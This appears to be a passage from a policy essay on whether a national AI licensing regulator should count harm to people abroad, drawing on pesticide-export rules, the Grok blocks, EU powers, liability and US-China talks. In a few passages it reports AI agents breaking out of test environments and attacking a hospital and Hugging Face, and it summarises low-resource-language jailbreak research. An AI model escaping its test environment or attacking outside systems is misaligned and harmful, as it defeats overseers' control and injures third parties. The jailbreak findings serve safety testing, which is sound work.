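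China would also have to change its rules before it could count foreign harm in return, because its approval process exempts models offered only abroad. Many of the best Chinese models have published weights, and those models would keep causing harm even if both governments later agreed to be careful.

A national regulator would refuse to license the coding model if doing so led other countries to spare Americans more than $7 billion of harm, or more than 70 cents for each dollar of harm that foreigners are spared. If the response were worth only 20 cents on the dollar, Americans would be spared $2 billion and the regulator would approve the licence. The carbon record gives no reason to assume a response as large as 70 cents, although two governments watching each other closely might reciprocate more than that record suggests.

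Here too, it will be hard to tell whether one country is responding to another or their policies just coincide. The American restrictions on Anthropic's models and China's talks about restricting its own exports could be the start of tit-for-tat restrictions, but both governments had their own security and commercial reasons.

Countries without frontier developers get the least from reciprocity. An American regulator who counted foreign harm only to get something in return would have reason to consider victims in China but hardly any to consider the Mexican taxpayers, because Mexico has no frontier models to restrain. Mexico could offer something else, such as help in catching the thieves, but its people's protection would then depend on how much the United States wanted that help, however large their losses were.

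## Whether receiving countries can protect their own people

Mexico has no frontier models, so it cannot offer to restrict its own in return for American restraint. It would need that restraint less if it could keep harmful models away from its people itself. Governments already screen imported food, medicines and cars. If every government could screen AI models equally well, an American regulator could leave losses abroad to the governments of the affected countries, and everyone's losses would still be counted.

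Whether a receiving country can protect its own people depends on how the model is distributed and where attackers use it. A government can order internet providers to block a paid service, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. A block at home also does not stop an attacker who uses the model in another country.

### Exports of pesticides banned at home

Rich countries have long relied on this reasoning when they sell dangerous goods abroad. In the United States, a company does not have to register a pesticide made solely for export. According to EPA's *Importing and Exporting Pesticides*, the foreign buyer signs a statement acknowledging that the product is not registered in the United States and cannot be sold there. The exporter sends the statement to the EPA, which notifies the importing country's government. Because the exporter can wait until the day of export,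 the goods may leave before that government hears of them. Some of these exports are pesticides that the United States has banned or severely restricted, according to an older EPA page, *Importing and Exporting Pesticides and Devices*.

The EU also lets companies make pesticides for export after banning them from its own farms. Greenpeace UK's investigative unit, Unearthed, collected nearly 2,000 export notices with the Swiss group Public Eye for *EU banned pesticide trade expands despite promises to end it* (2025). In 2024 companies planned to export about 122,000 tonnes of products containing 75 banned chemicals, up from 81,600 tonnes and 41 chemicals in 2018. Low- and middle-income countries were to receive 58% of the weight. The notices record planned rather than actual exports, and one large company said it had shipped well below its authorised amount.

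Exports of banned pesticides grew mainly because the EU banned dozens more of them in those years. Part of the rise may reflect how exports are counted, since a product that companies already exported enters the figures once the EU bans it. Even so, the EU placed no limit on exporting products it had judged too dangerous for its own farms.

Farmworkers bear some of the harm. In 2008 the EU banned the agricultural use of cyanamide, a chemical that makes vines bud early, because of signs that it harms the people who spray it. The German company Alzchem notified exports of 6,700 tonnes in 2024, and some of its cyanamide goes to South African vineyards. A worker there told Unearthed that she had sprayed it for four years without training and had developed a rash and a tight chest despite wearing protective clothing. Alzchem says that its distributors train users and that it provides free protective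 equipment.

Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) cites an analysis of Brazil's official records of pesticide poisoning in 2025. Of the cases in which the records identified a product, more than half, over 1,600, involved pesticides sold by Syngenta, Bayer or BASF. Nearly a third of those, roughly 500 cases, involved pesticides banned in Europe. The companies may have made some of the products outside the EU, so some of these poisonings may not have come from European exports.

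The companies reply that a European ban proves little about safety elsewhere. *How the EU and Mercosur agro-powerhouse Brazil differ on pesticides* (Matteucci, 2026) reports that 60% of the 330 active substances allowed in Brazil had no EU approval, while 73% of the 421 allowed in the EU had no Brazilian approval. Some of these gaps may have nothing to do with danger, because a company may never apply to sell a product where farmers don't need it. But the EU banned the fungicide mancozeb, Brazil's second-best-selling pesticide ingredient, after finding that it can harm fertility and unborn children, and those effects do not depend on which country the mother lives in.

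In 2020 the European Commission promised to stop companies making hazardous chemicals banned in the EU for export. It abandoned the plan in June 2026, arguing that a ban could "simply shift production outside the EU while penalising European companies", according to PAN Europe's *European Commission backtracks on promise to end EU exports*. Supporters of a permissive AI licence make a similar argument about Chinese models. France and Belgium had already passed their own export bans, but Denmark's environment ministry told Unearthed that companies can get around a national ban by shipping through an EU country without one. That loophole is a good reason to doubt national bans, but an EU-wide ban would close it.

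### Prior informed consent

The Commission now appears to favor improving the notices sent to importing countries, according to a letter from the End Toxic Pesticide Trade Coalition (2026). The coalition objects that notices do not stop the exports. The notices are part of the Rotterdam Convention, a treaty that has been in force since 2004 and had 165 parties by 2023. The United States signed it but never became a party.

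According to Selin (2023), in *The effectiveness of global chemicals treaties*, a party to the Rotterdam Convention that exports a chemical it has banned or severely restricted at home must notify the importing country before the first shipment, and again every year. Selin also describes a stronger rule for chemicals on the convention's own list. Each party must declare whether it will accept imports of each one, and the secretariat publishes the answers every six months so that exporting countries know them in advance. A country that refuses a listed chemical must also stop producing it, according to the Rotterdam Convention's *The Prior Informed Consent (PIC) Procedure*. A government therefore can't use a refusal to shield its own manufacturers from competition.

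In *Continuing large-scale global trade and illegal trade of highly hazardous chemicals*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) analysed 66,156 trade records for 46 listed chemicals from 2004 to 2019. They found that trade fell for more than 70% of the chemicals and concluded that the convention has helped. Selin cautions that the data cannot show how much the convention helped, because other influences, such as private agricultural standards, were growing at the same time.

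The study also found that at least 25.7 million of the 64.5 million tonnes traded, or about 40%, were illegal because one party had shipped a chemical to another that had formally refused consent. The figure is uncertain because trade records are poor. It may be too high because the researchers used the larger number when the importer's and exporter's records differed, or too low because it leaves out smuggling and all exports from the United States.

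Many governments also lack the staff to assess chemicals properly. In 2025 Bolivia had still not submitted all its import decisions, according to the BRS Conventions (2025), the joint secretariat of the Rotterdam Convention and two related treaties. A country that wants a pesticide added to the convention's list must show that it banned the product after evaluating the risk under local conditions. The convention's review committee examined 35 national bans and restrictions and found that many were not based on such an evaluation, according to IISD's *CRC 21 Advances Work on Pesticides Amid Evolving HHPs Governance Landscape*.

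A country that imports chemicals can inspect shipments at the port, and a treaty obliges most exporters to warn it. It would have neither advantage with an AI model, because models do not pass through ports and no treaty requires a licensing country to warn others about them.

### Blocking a paid service

Blocking a model works best when a company runs it on its own computers and sells access to it. In January 2026, people were using Grok, xAI's chatbot built into the social network X, to create sexual images of women and children without their consent. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it the next day. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026).

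Malaysia's communications regulator had already exchanged letters with X about safeguards. According to Marketing-Interactive (2026), the regulator said X's replies of 7 and 9 January relied on users to report bad images and did not address the risks in the tool's design.

According to eWeek's *Grok AI Still Operational in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* (2026), the governments had told internet providers to stop looking up Grok's address. Users quickly got around this by changing a setting or using a virtual private network, which makes them appear to be in another country. Some reports suggested that Indonesia had blocked the app but left the website open.

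X nevertheless changed the product. It first limited image generation on X to paying users, then announced that, worldwide, the Grok account there would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The separate Grok app could reportedly still produce explicit images. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks, saying that X had confirmed further safeguards but not saying what they were, and Indonesia followed by 1 February, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

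It is hard to know how much credit the two governments deserve. Other countries were considering action too, and Britain's technology secretary had threatened to back its regulator against X. The blocks may have had more effect by drawing publicity than by restricting access.

xAI also said that it would stop Grok from making such images in places where they are illegal. A local limit like this would stop a man in Kuala Lumpur from making a sexual image of his colleague. But it would not stop a man in a country with laxer laws from doing the same to any Malaysian woman whose photograph he found online. She is protected only if the limit applies everywhere, and the most Malaysia can do is demand a worldwide limit as a condition of doing business in Malaysia.

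### Complying, evading or leaving

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold describe contests like this one as a game. A government first regulates what companies do within its borders. Each company then chooses to comply, leave the market, or evade the rule by moving the regulated activity to a country with laxer rules while still serving the first country's customers. If a company evades the rule, the government can tolerate this or extend its law to what the company does abroad.

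Companies can easily evade a country's rules on digital products, because they can copy the products at little cost and supply them from abroad. Lancieri and colleagues give the example of Google Books. Google scanned the books in the United States, where copyright law was more favourable, and Europeans could still use the service. Companies sometimes leave a market or withhold products from it instead. Google and Meta pulled out of China rather than accept some of its rules, and Meta and Apple chose not to release some AI models in Europe, citing its unpredictable regulation.

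The article does not analyse small countries separately, although it expects large countries in particular to extend their laws abroad. A simple extension of the game shows why size matters. Let V be a developer's yearly profit in a country, C the yearly cost of obeying its rules and F the penalty the developer can expect for ignoring them. Complying is worth V − C to the developer, evading is worth V − F, and leaving is worth nothing. The developer therefore complies only if C is smaller than both V and F.

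Suppose the rule requires the developer to test its model in the local language and fix any faults, which costs $20 million a year however many customers it has. In a country where it earns $500 million a year, it will comply if the expected penalty is more than $20 million. In a country where it earns $5 million, it will never comply. It will ignore the rule if the expected penalty is below $5 million and leave the country if the penalty is higher. The small country's government can increase fines, but it has no quick way to increase what the developer earns there.

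If the developer leaves, local users lose the net benefit they got from the model. The government may then have to choose between the model as it is and no model. Several countries that share a language could improve their position by requiring the same test, because ten markets worth $5 million each would together justify spending $20 million on it.

Small countries sometimes benefit from a large one's rules without doing anything. After the EU required USB-C chargers, Apple adopted them for iPhones worldwide. Lancieri and colleagues doubt that European AI rules will spread the same way, because other governments consider the technology too important to let foreigners set the rules. Developers can also vary an AI service by location much more easily than Apple can vary a phone, as xAI proposed to do with Grok.

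A licensing country also has a reason to be lax. Ireland attracted technology companies with low taxes and light regulation, and gained well-paid jobs and exports while other EU countries bore part of the cost. A country that licenses AI models could do the same on a larger scale.

### What the European Union can demand

Few developers would willingly give up the EU market, so the EU can ask for much more than Malaysia can. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the London security think tank RUSI, explains that under the AI Act the Commission can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, if necessary through independent experts. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can restrict a model's sale in the EU and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.6 billion,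 3% would be $138 million.

The first test of these powers may be the incidents in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke out of test environments. In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was planning formal investigations of both companies, but there was no outcome yet.

The companies could argue that these incidents fall under the AI Act's exemption for research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If they do, the EU could decide which models Europeans may buy but could do nothing under the Act about an experiment in California in which a model attacked a hospital in Lyon.

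The European Commission uses the power it has on behalf of people in the EU, because the EU AI Act defines systemic risk by effects on the Union market. A developer might therefore fully satisfy the Commission by offering a safer version of its model in the EU and the original everywhere else.

### Open weights

A block or a fine cannot remove a model from computers that already hold a copy. *Beyond Training* rates twenty controls on models in use and finds that fifteen use technology that vendors already sell. It assumes that a commercial provider runs the model, so its ratings don't apply to people who run one on their own machines. Further training can also remove safeguards built into the model itself.

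A receiving country could still forbid its hospitals and banks from using a particular open model, or order websites to stop offering it. Law-abiding users would obey, but criminals would keep their copies. A ban on importing a pesticide eventually works because farmers use up their supply, but a model's weights never run out, and anyone with one copy can make any number of others.

Open weights also give receiving countries control over the models their own institutions use. A government with its own copy can test the model in local languages, adapt it to local services and keep using it if the licensing country cuts off access, as the United States did with Anthropic's models in June 2026. RUSI notes that Singapore's national programme builds on Qwen, an open model family from the Chinese company Alibaba. But open weights remove any chance of keeping the same models from attackers.

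### Attacks from a third country

Screening gives the least protection to people who never use the model. Anthropic reported that in late 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China, but the group used it anyway. Blocking Claude at home would not have protected a government whose ministry was among the targets.

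A rule about which AI models people may use would protect people least in poorer countries. In some countries more than half the population uses AI, but adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to Bengio and colleagues. The rule would protect few of the potential victims there, because most of them probably don't use AI themselves.

Blocking a model also means giving up its benefits. Foreigners gain $5 billion in surplus from the hypothetical coding model and suffer $15 billion in harm. If every foreign government blocked it, their people would lose the $5 billion, so they would be better off only if blocking prevented more than a third of the harm. If it prevented half, foreigners' net loss would fall from $10 billion to $7.5 billion. Americans would gain at most $7 billion, and less once the developer lost its foreign customers, so the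 world would still lose at least $0.5 billion.

A country that acts alone in blocking the model does worse, because it gives up its whole share of the surplus but stops only the attackers who live there and do not get around the block. An American regulator who leaves harm to foreign governments should therefore subtract only the harm those governments can prevent, and should count what they lose by preventing it.

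Better defences are often more useful than blocking a model. RUSI worries that concern about frontier models distracts from basic measures, such as proper login controls, resistance to phishing and checks on software suppliers. These measures protect a hospital whichever model the attackers use, including an open one. But they take money, skilled staff and time, and a government can prepare for a new kind of attack only if someone tells it what to expect.

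### Who has the information

At present the warning goes mainly to the licensing country. RUSI objects that nobody outside the US government can see its criteria for selecting models for early review. The EU, by contrast, has published the legal basis on which it can demand access.

No foreign government has a general right to see an American model before its release. Britain's AI Security Institute tested Fable 5's safeguards early because Anthropic invited it to. Anthropic also announced wider access to Mythos, including for European organisations, on the day Trump signed his June order. A company or the White House can withdraw this kind of access at short notice.

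Even the EU has some difficulty getting access to frontier models. According to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give its AI Office access because the office is a regulator. The EU's code of practice for AI developers calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but doesn't define the term. Some security researchers don't know how capable or restricted their version of a model is.

#### Tests in other languages

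A receiving country also needs to know how a model behaves in its own languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated 520 harmful requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani, for which little training text exists. OpenAI's GPT-4 gave a harmful response in at least one of these languages to 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% in English. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figures are a poor guide to current models, but the experiment shows that good results in English do not guarantee safety in other languages.

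In a 2025 joint exercise led by Singapore, national AI institutes from countries including Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Britain tested two open-weight models in ten languages, among them English, Mandarin, Swahili, Farsi and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, and intellectual property, along with attempts to bypass the models' safeguards. Both a language model and human reviewers graded the answers.

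The safeguards' strength varied with the language and the type of harm. The automated grader was also more reliable in some languages than in others, which is a problem for a small institute that cannot afford many human reviewers. The participants could run these tests without a developer's permission because the models' weights were public. To test a closed model, a country like Kenya would have to ask for early access or wait for the release, when its people would already be using the model.

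### When rich markets do the screening

One response is to let countries with large markets and capable regulators do most of the screening. But those regulators serve their own people, and their decisions can harm poorer countries. In January 2026 the European Commission pledged to ban food imports containing any residue of three fungicides, one of which Brazil still allows, according to Matteucci. France has also suspended imports with residues of mancozeb. A Brazilian grower can therefore buy mancozeb from a European company but can't sell crops with its residues in France.

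ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* criticizes European digital rules more broadly. Countries that want personal data to flow freely from the EU need the Commission to declare that their privacy laws are good enough. ITIF counted 16 such decisions, only two of them for countries in the Global South (Argentina and Uruguay). Kenya, India and South Africa had adopted European-style privacy laws but had not received a decision. ITIF also cites a finding that countries with a decision saw digital trade rise by up to 14%.

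ITIF's evidence of economic damage is weaker. It reports that data restrictions cut South Africa's output by 9.1% and Indonesia's by 7.8% between 2013 and 2018. The EU's privacy law took effect only in May 2018, so these figures cannot measure its impact. They also cover data restrictions rather than AI safety rules, and a safety rule that prevents an attack may be worth more to a poor country than it costs.

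Still, the complaint is partly valid for AI. If a Nairobi company builds a farming service on an American model and wants to sell it in Europe, it may have to pay for documents and tests designed for European risks. If the American developer responds to European rules by raising prices everywhere or delaying a release, Kenyan farmers bear part of the burden, although European officials never considered them.

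ITIF advises countries in the Global South to write flexible rules that suit their own needs and to strengthen regional cooperation. This is good advice for regulating a farming service, but it helps less when a thief abroad uses a model to break into a Kenyan bank, because Kenya's AI rules apply to neither the thief nor the developer's decision to release the model.

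## Licence conditions and agreements that protect people abroad

Kenya has no say in an American decision to release a model, but American law could make the developer pay for damage the model does in Nairobi. That damage would then be a loss to an American company, so even a regulator who counted only Americans' welfare would have to consider it. Licence conditions and agreements with other governments can also bring a national decision closer to the one a regulator would make if it weighed everyone's welfare, and under all these measures the regulator still works for its own country.

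### Making the developer pay for foreign harm

If Congress made the developer of the hypothetical coding model compensate everyone the model harms, the $15 billion owed to foreigners would lower the national total from +$7 billion to −$8 billion, and the regulator would refuse the licence. Payments to American victims would not change the total, because the money would stay in the country. The developer would probably not apply anyway, since it would owe $18 billion and make only $6 billion.

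If the foreign harm were $10 billion instead and everything else stayed the same, the model would do $13 billion of harm in all and bring $15 billion of benefits, so the world would gain $2 billion from its release. But the developer would keep the model off the market, because it would owe the full $13 billion and its profit would still be only $6 billion. The other $9 billion of benefits would go to users.

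| $ billion | Foreign harm of 15 | Foreign harm of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| World total | −3 | +2 |
| National total without liability | +7 | +7 |
| National total if the developer pays for foreign harm | −8 | −3 |
| Developer's profit after paying for all harm | −12 | −7 |

With full liability, the national total equals the world total minus foreign users' surplus, or $5 billion in this example. The regulator would therefore never approve a release that made the world worse off, but it would refuse some worth up to $5 billion to the world. The developer also ignores American users' surplus, so it might hold back a model worth up to $9 billion to the world.

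To recover the money from its users, the developer would have to charge them another $7 billion. That is more than three-quarters of their surplus, and a price rise that large would drive many of them away.

A court could instead make the developer pay only for the net loss abroad, meaning $10 billion of harm minus $5 billion of user surplus. The national total would then be +$2 billion, equal to the global total. But the people who gain from the model are mostly not the people it harms. Few courts would accept that a bank that lost $10 million to thieves should recover only $5 million because programmers elsewhere found the product useful.

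Governments could also contribute to a compensation fund. Suppose the countries whose programmers benefit paid in $4 billion and the American government paid slightly more than $3 billion. The developer's bill would drop just below its profit, every victim would get full compensation, and Americans and foreigners would each have a net gain of about $1 billion. Tran considers treaties on nuclear accidents and schemes that compensate people injured by vaccines as possible precedents, but doubts that their justification applies to AI. Vaccination benefits the public widely, and it is less clear why taxpayers should underwrite a software company's risks.

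Liability is attractive mainly because it gives the developer a reason to be careful, and public money also weakens that reason. Suppose a safeguard costs $1 billion and cuts the total harm from $13 billion to $4 billion. Without liability, the developer makes $6 billion without the safeguard and $5 billion with it. With full liability, it loses $7 billion without the safeguard and makes $1 billion with it. It therefore adds the safeguard and releases the model, and the world gains $10 billion.

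Congress could make developers pay only when they have been careless. The developer would still add the safeguard and would keep $5 billion of profit. But the national account would again leave out any remaining harm to foreigners, and victims would have to prove carelessness. Tran explains that this is hard with AI because developers cannot fully predict how their systems will behave, outsiders cannot easily see why a system did something, and several companies may have contributed to what it did.

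### What foreign victims could collect

A company cannot pay out more than it has. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage abroad, which is an expected loss of $10 billion. If the developer is worth $20 billion, the disaster would bankrupt it, so its expected payout is only $200 million, or 2% of the expected loss. A national regulator would count only that $200 million.

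Compulsory insurance would help, up to the limit insurers accept. Tran reports that major insurers are testing policies for losses caused by chatbot errors, where it is fairly easy to identify the victim and the amount lost. For nuclear accidents, governments have often had to cover losses above the private insurers' limit.

Foreign victims also have to win their cases. If they recover a share *q* of their losses, the national total for the original coding model is 7 − 15*q* billion dollars. This is negative only if *q* exceeds about 47%, so liability would not change the regulator's decision if most victims never sued.

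Many would not. Like the Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI, they would face doubts about which court could hear the case and which country's law applied. Countries also differ in their compensation standards, and some have courts too weak to handle such a case. The mayor knew which company's chatbot had accused him, but a clinic in Nairobi might not know which model the thieves had used.

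Congress could remove some of these obstacles without any other government's agreement. It could let foreign victims sue in American courts, where the developers have most of their assets. It could also adopt channelling, a rule from nuclear liability law that directs all claims to one company so that victims don't have to work out who in the supply chain was at fault. A licence could require the developer to carry insurance and to accept the judgments of courts wherever it sells the model. These changes would be politically difficult because Congress would be making American companies pay people who cannot vote in American elections.

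The idea that developers should pay has some support in Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that OpenAI's management, "not a bunch of agents", was responsible for the attack on Hugging Face, according to *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months*. But nobody had told those agents to attack, whereas when human thieves use a coding model, a court may decide that the thieves caused the loss and the developer did not.

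### Conditions in the licence

A regulator would refuse to license the original coding model for foreigners' sake only if it gave their welfare a weight above 0.7. A licence condition can be justified at a much lower weight. A condition that costs Americans $50 million and spares foreigners $1 billion of harm is worth imposing at any weight above 0.05, and it does not require any foreign government's agreement. A regulator that gave foreigners no weight would need an instruction from the legislature, or some benefit to Americans, before imposing a condition that cost Americans anything.

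The mildest condition is a separate report of the gains and losses abroad. The developer knows where its customers are, so it could supply figures on use, but estimates of harm would have to come partly from foreign governments. The report should list countries separately, because a single foreign total could hide a large loss in Kenya behind a gain in Germany. Reporting fails if nobody acts on it, or if the agency keeps the estimate vague to avoid embarrassment.

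#### Tests in other languages

The licensing regulator can demand tests that a small receiving country cannot, because the developer would lose far more without the licence than without that country's market. A developer would readily spend $200 million on testing in ten languages to keep a licence worth $6 billion.

Testing safeguards only in the languages of the largest markets could miss serious weaknesses, because criminals can write their prompts in whichever language the safeguards handle worst. Someone could use Zulu to get help with an attack on a hospital in Ohio, so even a regulator that weighs only domestic welfare has a reason to test languages that few customers use. Language tests would still miss some dangers to people abroad, such as a model's ability to break into the software their banks use.

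#### Releasing country by country

A licence could allow a release in a few countries first and in others after the early results. A regulator that considers only Americans' welfare would prefer the first release to be abroad, because it would learn just as much without counting any of the harm. The law could prevent this by requiring the first release to be at home or in countries whose governments have agreed to it.

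Under a staged release, people in the later countries would wait for the benefits, and countries with little capacity to monitor a new model would probably wait longest. Staging also protects users better than it protects other people, since a thief in a country that has the model can use it to rob a bank in a country that does not have it yet. It works only if the developer can tell its customers apart, and in June 2026 Anthropic could not do this by nationality. Location is easier to check, but people can disguise it.

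#### Warning other governments

Warning other countries before a model's release would do more for people who never use it. The Rotterdam Convention on hazardous chemicals and the 2001 articles on cross-border harm already provide for such warnings, but a licensing country could give them without joining any treaty.

Suppose the regulator delays the release of the original coding model, which causes $15 billion of foreign harm, by two months and warns other governments. Assume again that the model would have been in use for 24 months, and that it is still retired on the original date. The delay reduces Americans' net gain by about $0.6 billion and foreign users' surplus by about $0.4 billion. If foreign banks and hospitals use the time to repair their networks and prevent a third of the harm in the remaining 22 months, foreign harm falls from $15 billion to about $9.2 billion, and the world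 total rises from −$3 billion to about +$1.8 billion. A regulator would accept the delay even if it gave foreign welfare a weight of only 0.11.

The result depends on how much the repairs achieve, and a government with few skilled staff might not repair much in two months. A warning detailed enough to help a hospital would also help an attacker, and sharing it with twenty governments makes a leak more likely. Some of those governments' intelligence services might exploit the flaws. The licensing country could reduce these dangers by telling software suppliers first, because a supplier can fix a flaw once for customers in every country. That would not help a hospital whose software is no longer maintained by any supplier.

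### Accepting each other's safety checks

A national regulator that protects people abroad can also get something in return from other governments. *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) reports the conclusions of an expert meeting at Oxford about a law the British government was then preparing. The paper recommends that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators where it can, and keep the power to step in directly in an emergency. The law would cover foreign companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the United Kingdom.

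This would give an American regulator a commercial reason to consider foreign harm. If American officials checked a model for dangers to Britain, its developer could avoid a second review in London. British officials would have no good reason to accept a review that covered only dangers to Americans. Caputo and colleagues concede that no country can build such a system alone.

Countries would need common rules mainly for harms they cannot stop at their own borders, such as cyberattacks from abroad. Caputo and colleagues also expect domestic law to influence foreign companies without a treaty, through what they call a "London Effect". That influence may not reach far beyond Britain, because developers can easily offer different versions of their models in different countries.

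### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues proposed a more forceful arrangement in 2023. Governments would create an International AI Organization to check whether each country's regulation of civilian AI met an agreed minimum standard. It would certify countries, leaving national regulators to deal with companies. This would make it easier for the United States or China to take part, because no international inspector would need to see their developers' secrets. They based the proposal on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

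Certified countries would ban imports of goods whose supply chains included an uncertified country's AI, and could also stop selling that country specialised chips. If the standard required regulators to prevent serious harm abroad, an American official who approved the coding model would be risking the country's certificate. The official could then refuse the licence purely for Americans' sake if losing the certificate would cost them more than $7 billion. But that loss should be compared with the value of all the licences refused to keep the certificate. If the United States would otherwise grant ten such licences, it would give up $70 billion.

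Trade bans usually work poorly because each country would like the others to bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement of the ban a condition of certification, so that a country that kept trading freely with non-members would lose its own certificate. Members could then avoid enforcing the rules only by acting together.

The proposal would also give countries without frontier developers seats on the board alongside those that have them, so Mexico, for example, could argue for a standard that covered harm to Mexicans. The organisation could monitor companies on behalf of governments that lack the staff to do so.

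The scheme needs the largest markets to join. If the United States stayed out, members would have to turn away goods made with American AI, which by now would include much ordinary software. A customs officer could not tell whether a German carmaker had used an American model to write the code for its brakes. An import ban also would not stop people from downloading open models. And a certificate would show only that a country's regulatory system met the standard, so a certified country could still license a model that did serious harm abroad.

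Trager and colleagues expected that governments might have to start with a small group and expand it. They also hoped that states could agree on the structure within six months of a global summit. Three years later, the American government opposes the approach. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said in September that Washington would press members of the G20, a group of large economies, not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada signalled that it would argue for more attention to public trust and safety.

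### What the United States and China have agreed

The American government has been more willing to talk to China directly. Before President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026). After the visit, both governments announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with a meeting to follow in November. Neither government's statement, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), mentions licences or limits on releases. Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" and that he did not want to open up its work to China, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

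In November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency. Such an exchange would bear most directly on licensing decisions. It could help each government find dangers it had missed, but it would not oblige either to count harm to the other's people.

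Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He did not explain what these would require, when officials would negotiate them or how they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Bessent said the two presidents had also agreed that a human must be involved in any major military operation. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes a more general account from the Chinese state news agency, in which Xi urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

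The United States and China have therefore firmly committed only to keep talking and to set up a way of warning each other. A fast warning could limit the damage if an American AI agent broke into Chinese networks, but it would come after the agent's release. The commitments don't extend to other countries. If a Chinese model helped thieves attack Mexico, nothing announced so far would require Beijing to tell the Mexican government.

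### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

The British proposal would include more countries but is at an earlier stage. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for a "Manchester Compact" on AI, which he hopes to agree during Britain's G20 presidency. The leaders' summit is on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long to act.

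10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four aims. People should be able to control AI systems and step in when something goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public good and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

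The second aim could matter most to receiving countries if "governments" includes those that did not license the model. Burnham has not said whether it does, or whether those governments would learn of a danger before release. None of the four aims covers how a licensing country should weigh harm abroad or who would pay for it.

No other government has yet signed up. According to Enikos.gr's *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, few people know what form the compact would take, and it would need American and Chinese approval. Some British officials envisage governments starting with technical standards that AI companies could largely police themselves, then attempting a formal agreement on regulation, which the United States, China or both would probably resist.

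Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before this month's G20 summit in Miami, which is not expected to hold a separate session on AI. Burnham has also offered other countries the institute's help in making frontier models safe. That offer does not depend on the compact, so it could help receiving countries sooner. But if a model's weights are not public, the institute can test it before release only with the developer's cooperation or a government order.
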